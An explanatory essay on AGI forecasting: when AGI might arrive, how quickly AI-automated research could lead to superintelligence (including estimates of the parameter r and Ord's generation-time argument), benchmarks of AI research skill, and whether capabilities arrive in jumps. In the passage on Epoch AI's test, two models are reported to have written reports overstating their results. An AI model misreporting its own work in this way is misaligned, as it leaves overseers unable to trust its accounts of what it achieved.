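Adoption affects the consequences of AGI but not its forecast date, since most forecasts date the ability and not its use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and write that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Invention determines when AGI arrives, and they give only tentative reasons to expect it to be slow, such as researchers crowding around fashionable ideas and the cost of computing power.

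Applications fall in between. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need separate development in each industry to learn it. If a system needs two years of custom engineering before it can do an insurance clerk's job, a forecaster has to decide whether it was already capable of the job before the engineering. If the definition of AGI requires AI to learn a job as a new employee would, the system doesn't qualify and AGI comes later.

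They also argue that as machines take over some tasks, those tasks lose their economic value and people move to others, so the goal of an AI that does "all economically valuable work" keeps moving further away. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's definition of AGI, but a forecaster can avoid it by using a fixed list of today's jobs.

Forecasters with short timelines mostly reply by giving separate dates for when AI could do the work and when it will. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it *will* be doing half of them less than ten years after reaching that point. The personal computer took about twenty years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster. Alexander also expects AI to help with its own adoption. Companies that bought computers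 had to hire people to install and secure them and to train staff, while a sufficiently capable AI could do all of that itself. Regulation is his main reason for thinking that adoption might take longer.

Another reply is that AI companies can use their own models without waiting for anyone else. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms won't delay the next model much.

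### What current methods may lack

The argument that implies the longest delay is that AGI needs a new invention. On this view, language models lack some essential ability that more computing power and training of the present kind won't supply. Most of the researchers on the AAAI panel seem to have believed something like this in 2025. Sceptics disagree about which ability is missing.

Yann LeCun thinks AI needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. Language models learn by predicting text, which he thinks contains too little information about the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. His forecast is less sceptical than his reputation suggests. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

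François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system that has practised a million similar problems shows little intelligence by solving another. The 2026 results weakened this argument the most, because Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 only months after earlier models had failed almost completely. In 2025, Chollet had already cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. The games can't show whether a model that works out a puzzle in an afternoon can also learn a trade over a year.

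Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are too unreliable because they imitate patterns in data without a dependable way to reason about facts. He wants to combine them with explicit rules and logic. In August 2026 he was still offering to bet against Musk's dates. Computer-checked proofs overcome part of his objection, since a model's mistakes matter less when software rejects every one of them. Most work has no such checker, and there the results support him, because passing one time in ten is not reliable enough for work such as tax advice.

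Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with simple tasks for his show, such as choosing clips and tidying transcripts, and the experience made him expect AGI later. An employee becomes useful by remembering corrections and noticing what the boss likes, while a model retains little from one session to the next. In a June 2025 essay, he gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. The tax results in DAYJOB leave the 2028 forecast open, with about two years to go.

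Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared this worry in October 2025. He called AI agents "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. By December he was comparing the new coding agents to a "powerful alien tool" and saying he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He had changed his mind about whether agents are useful, but that doesn't show whether they can learn a job.

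His reversal does weaken the general form of the argument. Wiblin found no progress on world models or learning on the job in the months before coding agents took off. As far as he could tell, companies had simply used more computing power and more reinforcement learning, until models made few enough mistakes at each step to finish long tasks. Sceptics had named several abilities that agents would need, and useful agents arrived without them. The same could happen with AGI. But a programmer can describe a task fully, test the result and start again, and a manager often can't do any of those things.

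### Wiblin's review of the evidence

In January 2026, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* explained why forecasters had been moving their dates later. By the time he published it, many of them were moving their dates earlier again. In his second review, recorded on 3 July, he considers whether each new piece of evidence should have surprised him.

| Evidence by July 2026 | His verdict on AGI | What has happened since |
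|---|---|---|
| Useful agents came about a year earlier than he expected | Sooner | GPT-6 Astra's time horizon reached about a working week |
| AI revenue exploded | Sooner | Growth continued, but more slowly |
| Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research | Sooner | METR estimated that progress there had doubled |
| A very large new model put AI three months ahead of trend | Sooner | – |
| AI stayed cheap compared with people on longer tasks | Sooner | – |
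| Time horizons doubled every four months | As expected | Still doubling about that fast in November |
| AI produced an original result in mathematics | Unclear | AI solved two Millennium Prize problems |
| AI remained bad at messy work | Later | 65% of the marks on Epoch AI's tasks, 10.8% on tax work |

The last verdict rests partly on two real businesses that the company Andon Labs put under AI management. The AI in charge of a café in Stockholm hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and applied to the police for permission for outdoor seating, using a floor plan it had made up. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them. After two months, the café had sold about $10,000 of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. At the other business, a shop in San Francisco, the balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months, mostly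 because of rent.

Many new cafés run by people fail too, so Wiblin considers it a partial success that the businesses function at all. In both the shop and a simulated vending machine business, the models' main weakness was strategy. They dealt with whatever came up and rarely planned how the business could make money. In the simulation, the best models turned $500 into about $10,000, while its designers think a good human player could make over $60,000.

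Overall, Wiblin moved his AGI forecast about a year earlier. That is a small change given that five pieces of evidence pointed to earlier dates and only one to later dates, but the five aren't independent. Better coding agents explain much of the revenue and much of the speed-up at Anthropic, so those three largely reflect a single improvement. He now finds it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research in 2028, but also sees a real chance that this will take until the mid-2030s.

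His case for the later date depends mostly on things that nobody outside the companies has measured. The most important is how much training on checkable problems improves AI at everything else. More of the same training could produce a competent manager if the benefit is large, but if it is small, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre shopkeeper. He also expects AI companies to be using so much of the world's chip production by 2030 that computing power can't keep growing as fast. The autumn's mathematical results came after his review, but he had already said he would assume AI was going to be superhuman at mathematics and would watch the cafés instead.

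### Two readings of the same facts

An accounting firm in 2029 might have an AI that passes every professional exam but still needs a person beside it when it works on a client's books. Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could blame the firm, because nobody has written down how it treats its older clients, the insurer requires a human signature, and the partners haven't reorganised the work. Someone who thinks AGI is still years away could answer that a new graduate would face the same obstacles and learn the unwritten rules within months, and that if the AI can't, it is missing an ability the job requires.

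Both people would have predicted that AI would score high on tests and that employment would change little, so neither fact shows which of them is right. Patel takes the second view. He thinks big companies have been slow to use AI because it is hard to get it to do ordinary human work, not because their managers are stodgy.

Evidence from settings with few barriers to adoption is more useful. In the Remote Labor Index, no insurer, regulator or reluctant manager stands in the way, yet the best AI still fails 84% of the projects. Epoch AI's staff, who study AI, are willing to hand over their work, but the best models get only two thirds of the marks on it. In both cases, the AI isn't good enough. Programming looks different. At Anthropic, where nobody needs persuading to use AI, Claude writes 80% of the code that goes into use, so slower adoption of coding agents elsewhere may well be due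 to institutions.

For most other work, then, the gap in ability is real today, but we can't tell from that how long it will last. If AI reaches 90% on the Remote Labor Index in 2027 or 2028 while offices change little, "AGI soon, wide use later" will look right. If the score gets stuck at 40% while AI keeps getting better at mathematics, the people who say that something is missing will have a much stronger case. New companies could be another test, since they have no old habits to change. Wiblin says that if Andon Labs' shops start making a profit in competition with human managers, he will take it as a sign that AGI is close.

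## How long from AGI to superintelligence

The time from AGI to superintelligence depends mostly on how well AI companies can use their own models to build better ones, which they could do even if AI takes years to learn to run a café. Some forecasters expect the gap to last only months, while the researchers surveyed by Müller and Bostrom gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years.

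The fastest progress could also start before AGI arrives, because an AI could do all of an AI company's research without being good at tax or architecture. Under a strict definition of AGI, such as LEAP's, the system that masters the last occupation might already be far better than people at most others, leaving almost no time between AGI and superintelligence.

### Good's argument

The original case for a short gap comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper. It runs roughly as follows:

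1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

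The first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth leads to an explosion only if the improvements are big enough and come quickly enough. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

Good's machine is also superintelligent from the start, so we can't use his argument to estimate how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. The modern version starts with AI that is only as good as a human researcher. A company with enough chips could run a huge number of copies, and better software would let the same chips run more.

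### The modern version

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this version in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed the same. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods and data. If software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

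Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort, counting all the effort since the field began. One more doubling of efficiency then requires total effort to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, but there are twice as many AIs to do the work. The time it takes changes by a factor of

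$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

If $r$ is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last. With twice the workforce, that work takes 0.71 times as long, so progress speeds up. If $r$ is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research. The threshold is an $r$ of 1.

The next table shows how much depends on this number. It assumes the first doubling after full automation takes three months, and gives the time needed for ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times more efficient.

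| $r$ | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long as the last | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 1 | the same time | 2.5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 13 years |
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | about 4,500 years |

Nobody expects to wait 4,500 years, because companies would keep buying chips and the extra hardware would keep AI improving. A low $r$ only means that AI researchers can't sustain an explosion through better software alone.

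The highest and lowest values in the table come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for $r$, with a middle estimate of 1.2. They guessed that full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

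### Why estimates of r are so uncertain

To estimate $r$, researchers have to compare past research effort with past improvements in software, and they have poor data on both. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI tried to estimate $r$ in two ways.

They first measured effort by counting published papers. The central estimates of $r$ were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas from other fields. For instance, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision.

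Their second method uses OpenAI's spending on computing power and its number of staff since late 2022. If progress has been steady, then

$$r = \frac{g_A}{\epsilon g_K + (1-\epsilon)g_L},$$

where $g_A$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power and staff, and $\epsilon$ is how much of research output depends on computing power. Ho and Whitfill put the growth rates at 1.1, 1.3 and 0.85 a year, and $\epsilon$ at about 0.67, the share of research money that goes on computing. This gives

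$$\frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96,$$

which is almost exactly on the threshold. An error of 10% in the growth of software efficiency would be enough to turn a fizzle into an explosion, or the reverse, and Ho and Whitfill have only an average growth rate to work with. They also leave out work by academics, which OpenAI's researchers can read and use. They suspect that academic research has grown more slowly, in which case the true value of $r$ is higher.

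Even a perfect estimate from past data might not apply once AI automates research. Economists designed the underlying model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. After automation, the research workforce could grow a thousandfold in a few years. The model would then predict almost instant progress, although researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

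It also counts AIs without accounting for how intelligent they are. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little. A company might do better using its efficiency gains to train a smarter model than running more copies of the old one. Nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, so the ten doublings in the table are only an illustration.

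### What could slow the loop

Computing power is the most serious constraint, because AI researchers need it both to run experiments and to run the AI. When the workforce doubles but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only half as many experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the effect by assuming that computing power accounts for two thirds of research output. In that case, doubling the number of AI researchers raises output by only $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26 times. If $r$ is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, so it takes

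$$\frac{1.41}{1.26} \approx 1.12$$

times as long as the last, and what looked like an explosion gradually slows down. In effect, the adjustment divides $r$ by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1.

This result depends heavily on how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If they can't do so at all, the supply of computing power limits how fast progress can go, whatever the value of $r$. If better researchers can get the same information from far fewer experiments, the shortage matters much less. Ho and Whitfill want this tested directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

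Tasks that AI can't do are another constraint. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $s$ times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

times faster. Speeding up 90% of the work by a factor of 50 makes research about 8.5 times faster overall. No further improvement in that 90% can push the figure past 10, because people still have to do the remaining tenth. OpenAI's own account of its research automation, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it, expects the tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. To keep track of them, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5.

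Physical work also takes time. A superintelligence might design a better chip in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build the factory. Skills that depend on data from the real world, such as running a laboratory or selling houses, can't improve faster than the data come in. The estimates of $r$ allow for good ideas becoming harder to find, but they don't include a hard limit on how efficient software can get. A real explosion would slow as it approached that limit, which might be far above human ability or not far above it.

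### Ord's case against an explosion

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks AI improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible. He gave his reasons in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

Ord contrasts two pictures of self-improvement. In the older one, a single program repeatedly rewrites its own code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can react. Today he sees a gradual loop in which thousands of people and AI systems work together, with AI taking over coding and simple experiments first. But coding may not be what holds research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice when a whole approach is wrong, and invent new designs, and Ord doesn't think AI has shown that it can do these things. Even if AI could replace researchers completely, progress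 might level off as AI systems became more complex and harder to improve.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published the following month, Ord (2026) objects that the usual models treat improvement as continuous, when it comes in steps. A company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He proves that, even if each generation is a bigger improvement than the last, AI ability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before then.

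He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink that far. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

Ruling out infinity doesn't rule out a very short gap, though. Imagine that each generation doubles AI's ability, that the first takes six months, and that each later one takes half as long as the one before. With no lower limit, infinitely many generations would fit into a year. If no generation can take less than a month, the first ten take

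$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 7 \times 1 = 17.5$$

months. The curve never becomes vertical, but AI still improves a thousandfold in a year and a half.

Ord accepts this. He thinks progress could plausibly grow exponentially at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, grow exponentially again at the much faster machine speed, and finally level off. He points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

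His result also makes an explosion harder to recognise. If a measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual models imply that it will become infinite. Ord shows that the same figures also fit growth that always stays finite. Measurements over a limited period cannot show which kind of growth is under way, so he suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

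He adds that efficiency could rise sharply without producing superintelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might fail at work whose quality no program can check. A very intelligent new system might also lack work experience, like a brilliant new graduate. Ord thinks gaining the experience needed for senior roles could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the role.

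Cotra thinks the window could be a year or less. If the first doubling takes three months, fitting ten doublings into a year requires an $r$ of about 1.6, which is above Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate but well inside their range. An $r$ of 1 would also be enough if every doubling took only five weeks.

She and Ord disagree less than it seems, because her short window starts only once AI can do the research, and much of his doubt is about whether AI will be able to do all of it soon. Testing AI on research can help answer that question, but it can't measure $r$.

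### How good AI is at AI research

The strongest result in AI's favour is about choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

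They scored how efficiently the model used computing time compared with the expert. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain result and the model needed 10, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on average, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282, while a human attempt cost $9,123, including the expert's pay.

This matters for the chip shortage because a researcher who needs half as many hours of experiments benefits as much as one whose hardware runs twice as fast. The models' efficiency has also doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every fourteen months before that. If the recent rate continues, it will reach about 37 times the expert level a year after Opus 5.5. That estimate is very rough, since the margin of error on the doubling time gives a range of 12 to 300 times.

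Several other results from the same study are less impressive:

- The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated. It has doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but they don't get correspondingly further with the time they save.
- None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new idea. Nearly all tuned a known recipe or combined existing methods, as most of the human experts' submissions did too.
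- When the models had to work without a scoring program, their efficiency roughly halved, although this was tested on only four problems.
- In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best humans checked how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that better choice of experiments alone would be enough to produce runaway growth rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because the calculation assumes that skill on small, easily scored problems grows as fast as skill at a leading company's research.

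AI is worse at choosing which problems to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. The test also measures only agreement with experts, and nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research.

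*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the problem.

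This is the most direct evidence that AI lacks the inventiveness Ord describes, but the test is harsh. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most people who try to invent a training method also fail. A fairer comparison would give the same problem to human researchers who hadn't seen the answer. The test will also be hard to repeat, because new models learn about published methods during training.

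In July, Kirgis and colleagues had tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. They knew the questions better than anyone, though they may have favoured their own approach, and two projects are too few to give a success rate. A post about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, attributes the failures to a lack of creativity and judgement, and says the team will repeat the test regularly to see how quickly this changes.

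The tests suggest that AI is now excellent at running experiments on a well-defined problem but poor at coming up with new ideas. Whether that is enough for a short gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on how much progress in AI comes from new ideas. If most progress comes from trying many small variations and keeping what works, AI could soon do nearly all of the research, but if progress depends on rare inventions like the Transformer, faster experiments will help much less.

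### What the companies report

Tests on separate problems can't show whether a company as a whole is moving faster. To find out, researchers have to look at how quickly its models improve, and the evidence from different companies conflicts.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

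A steady rate shows that AI can write most of a company's code without causing explosive progress. AI may still have contributed. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace, as the $r$ model predicts when $r$ is below 1.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or he may have used the term loosely to mean any help from AI. The October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements.

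METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

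OpenAI says that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record high in August. Its researchers were using coding agents more by then, but they also had more computing power, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from AI. More experiments also don't necessarily produce more discoveries.

Doubling the rate of progress falls far short of an intelligence explosion. It would cut a ten-year project to five years. An explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing, and a single estimate can't show whether it will. If METR repeats its assessment at Anthropic, the change between the two estimates will be more informative than either one.

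### Slowing down on purpose

All these calculations assume that companies go as fast as they can. Companies could choose to go slower, so the length of the gap is partly a matter of policy. In "Plan A" of the scenario *AI 2040*, for example, people deliberately take a slower route to superintelligence.

Ord gives several reasons why people might want a longer gap. AI safety research may not speed up as much as research on AI capabilities. A model with harmful goals could pass them on to every model it helps to build. Society usually learns to regulate a technology from its early, minor accidents, and a sudden jump could skip that stage. The first company to automate its research could gain a lead that nobody else can close, which gives every company a reason to hurry.

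A delay by one company may achieve very little. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

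The six weeks shrink to a few days, probably because so much other work continues. Anthropic's competitors haven't stopped, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so its staff can use the time to find improvements for the model they will train in January.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, an experiment that could matter more in the long run. In Ord's terms, this puts a lower limit on the generation time. Two extra weeks lengthen a six-month generation by only 8%, but if AI cuts the time to one month, they lengthen it by nearly 50%. The rule therefore slows the loop proportionally more as generations get shorter, though older models can continue the research during the wait.

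A binding limit on the pace of progress would have a much larger effect. Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it, and one form he considers is a cap on how much AI may improve each year. If superintelligence is ten doublings of software efficiency beyond AGI and governments allow two doublings a year, the gap would be five years even if $r$ were 3.6. Inspectors would have to measure those doublings inside companies that want to keep their methods secret, in every country with enough chips to compete.

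## Whether AI abilities arrive in sudden jumps

A trend line can predict when AGI will arrive only if AI keeps improving fairly smoothly. If abilities arrive in large, sudden jumps, AGI could come years earlier than trends predict, with little warning. Since 2024, AI progress has sped up more than it has jumped. But smooth progress can have sudden effects, and people often mistake those for a jump in ability.

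### Four kinds of threshold

People who say that AI will cross a threshold may mean a jump in ability, a jump in usefulness, a jump in what the public sees, or a formal declaration that AGI exists.

AI abilities jump when a new system can do far more than the best earlier one. It would be a clear jump, for example, if the best models could do a day's work unaided and a new model a month later could do a year's.

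A small gain in ability can cause a large jump in usefulness. A self-driving taxi that needs rescuing once a day has to carry a safety driver, but one that needs rescuing once a year doesn't. Engineers may spend a decade steadily reducing the failures, but the taxi can stop carrying a safety driver as soon as they are rare enough.

The public can also see a jump where engineers don't. ChatGPT astonished people in November 2022, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to March of that year. OpenAI's main changes were to train the model for conversation and let anyone use it for free.

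A formal declaration, such as a majority verdict from LEAP's panel that AGI exists, is always sudden, because it happens on a particular day.

### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years early the record had come. They also judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to be clear.

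| Size of jump, in years of earlier progress | Events |
|---|---|
| More than 100, with a clear earlier trend | 10 |
| 10 to 100, with a clear earlier trend | 5 |
| At least 10, but with an unclear earlier trend | 48 |

Nuclear weapons are the cleanest case. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the amount of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of it. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2, which is one doubling every 500 years. In 1945 the bomb dropped on Nagasaki reached about 4,500. At the old pace, that would have taken about

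$$500 \times \log_2\frac{4500}{2} \approx 5{,}600$$

years. Physicists had recently discovered a new source of energy, governments spent a fortune on exploiting it, and a chain reaction only works above a certain mass of material. But Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

The study gives several base rates, and they suggest very different odds for AI. The average trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a jump of more than a century. Counting by records instead, 1.4% of new data points were jumps of that size. AI sets records far more often than shipbuilders or bridge engineers did. If a measure of AI ability gets five new records a year, 1.4% for each one gives

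$$1 - 0.986^5 \approx 7\%$$

a year. Large jumps also accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The rate per year is probably the worst guide for a field that fits so much progress into each year.

All these rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps. It also offered to pay people for good examples, in an appeal that Discover publicised, and this gave them a reason to suggest dramatic cases such as the atomic bomb. Grace therefore treats the share of trends with a large jump, 32%, as at best an upper limit on the chance that a trend picked at random contains one.

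Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve used to project the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an ordinary projection of ship sizes. But warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth did not continue along the curve, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. People who expect AI to improve superexponentially could likewise see no jump where others see an enormous one.

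Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also works badly for a trend as fast as AI's. The time horizon has recently doubled every four months. If it went overnight from a working day to a working year, that 250-fold increase would be about eight doublings, or less than three years of earlier progress. AI Impacts wouldn't count it as even a moderate jump, though it would transform the software industry.

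The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. The biggest jump in computer chess was only about four years ahead of the trend, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was also a few years ahead. Two trends in narrow systems are weak evidence about general systems.

Someone watching the right measure could have predicted some jumps. Aeroplanes got faster and flew farther for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record jumped even though planes had improved gradually. AI could make a similar jump in any job where it is useless until it can do the whole job.

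### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to gain some abilities in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely do three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) began to get sums right. Wei and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from the small models' results.

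Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests came from two all-or-nothing scoring methods. If the right answer is 4,721 and a model writes 4,722, exact scoring gives it zero, the same score as an answer with every digit wrong. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

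Both papers studied models that are now very old, and later work supports part of each. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On several tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they improved. This happened even with smoother scoring, so the choice of scoring method can't explain every case.

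In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that when they gave small models extra training on a task, improvement began in weaker models than it otherwise would. This sometimes let them predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That is useful warning, but it may cover only one generation of models.

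The argument about scoring has therefore not solved the practical problem that a forecaster can know how well next year's model will predict text without knowing whether it will be able to run a shop. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that when OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

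### A task with fifty steps

A lot of real work is all-or-nothing, even if scoring laboratory tests that way may understate what a model can do. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the AI has the same chance, $p$, of getting each step right. Its chance of completing the task is $p^{50}$.

| Steps done correctly | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

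On a 50-step task where any mistake means failure, raising an AI's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% turns it from a system that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. If its error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every six months, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28%, 53% and then 73% over two years. A manager who tries the AI only at the beginning and end of that period will think its ability jumped, though its error rate fell at a steady pace.

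The AI reaches the same threshold later on longer tasks. With errors halving every six months, it has an even chance of completing a 50-step task after about 17 months and a 500-step task after about 37. Jobs differ in length and in how serious a mistake would be, so smooth progress should take AI past many small thresholds over a period of years rather than make it useful for everything at once.

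A true jump is still possible, however, because real mistakes can sometimes be repaired. If an AI that gets 99% of steps right learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, 99.9% of its steps end up right, and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 61% to 95%. If a single change in training taught it that skill, the whole improvement could appear between one model and the next.

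### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had the best-known debate about jumps in 2021. They disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from having little effect on the world to having overwhelming power very quickly. Christiano thought someone would build a slightly worse AI with slightly smaller effects before anyone built one that could transform the world.

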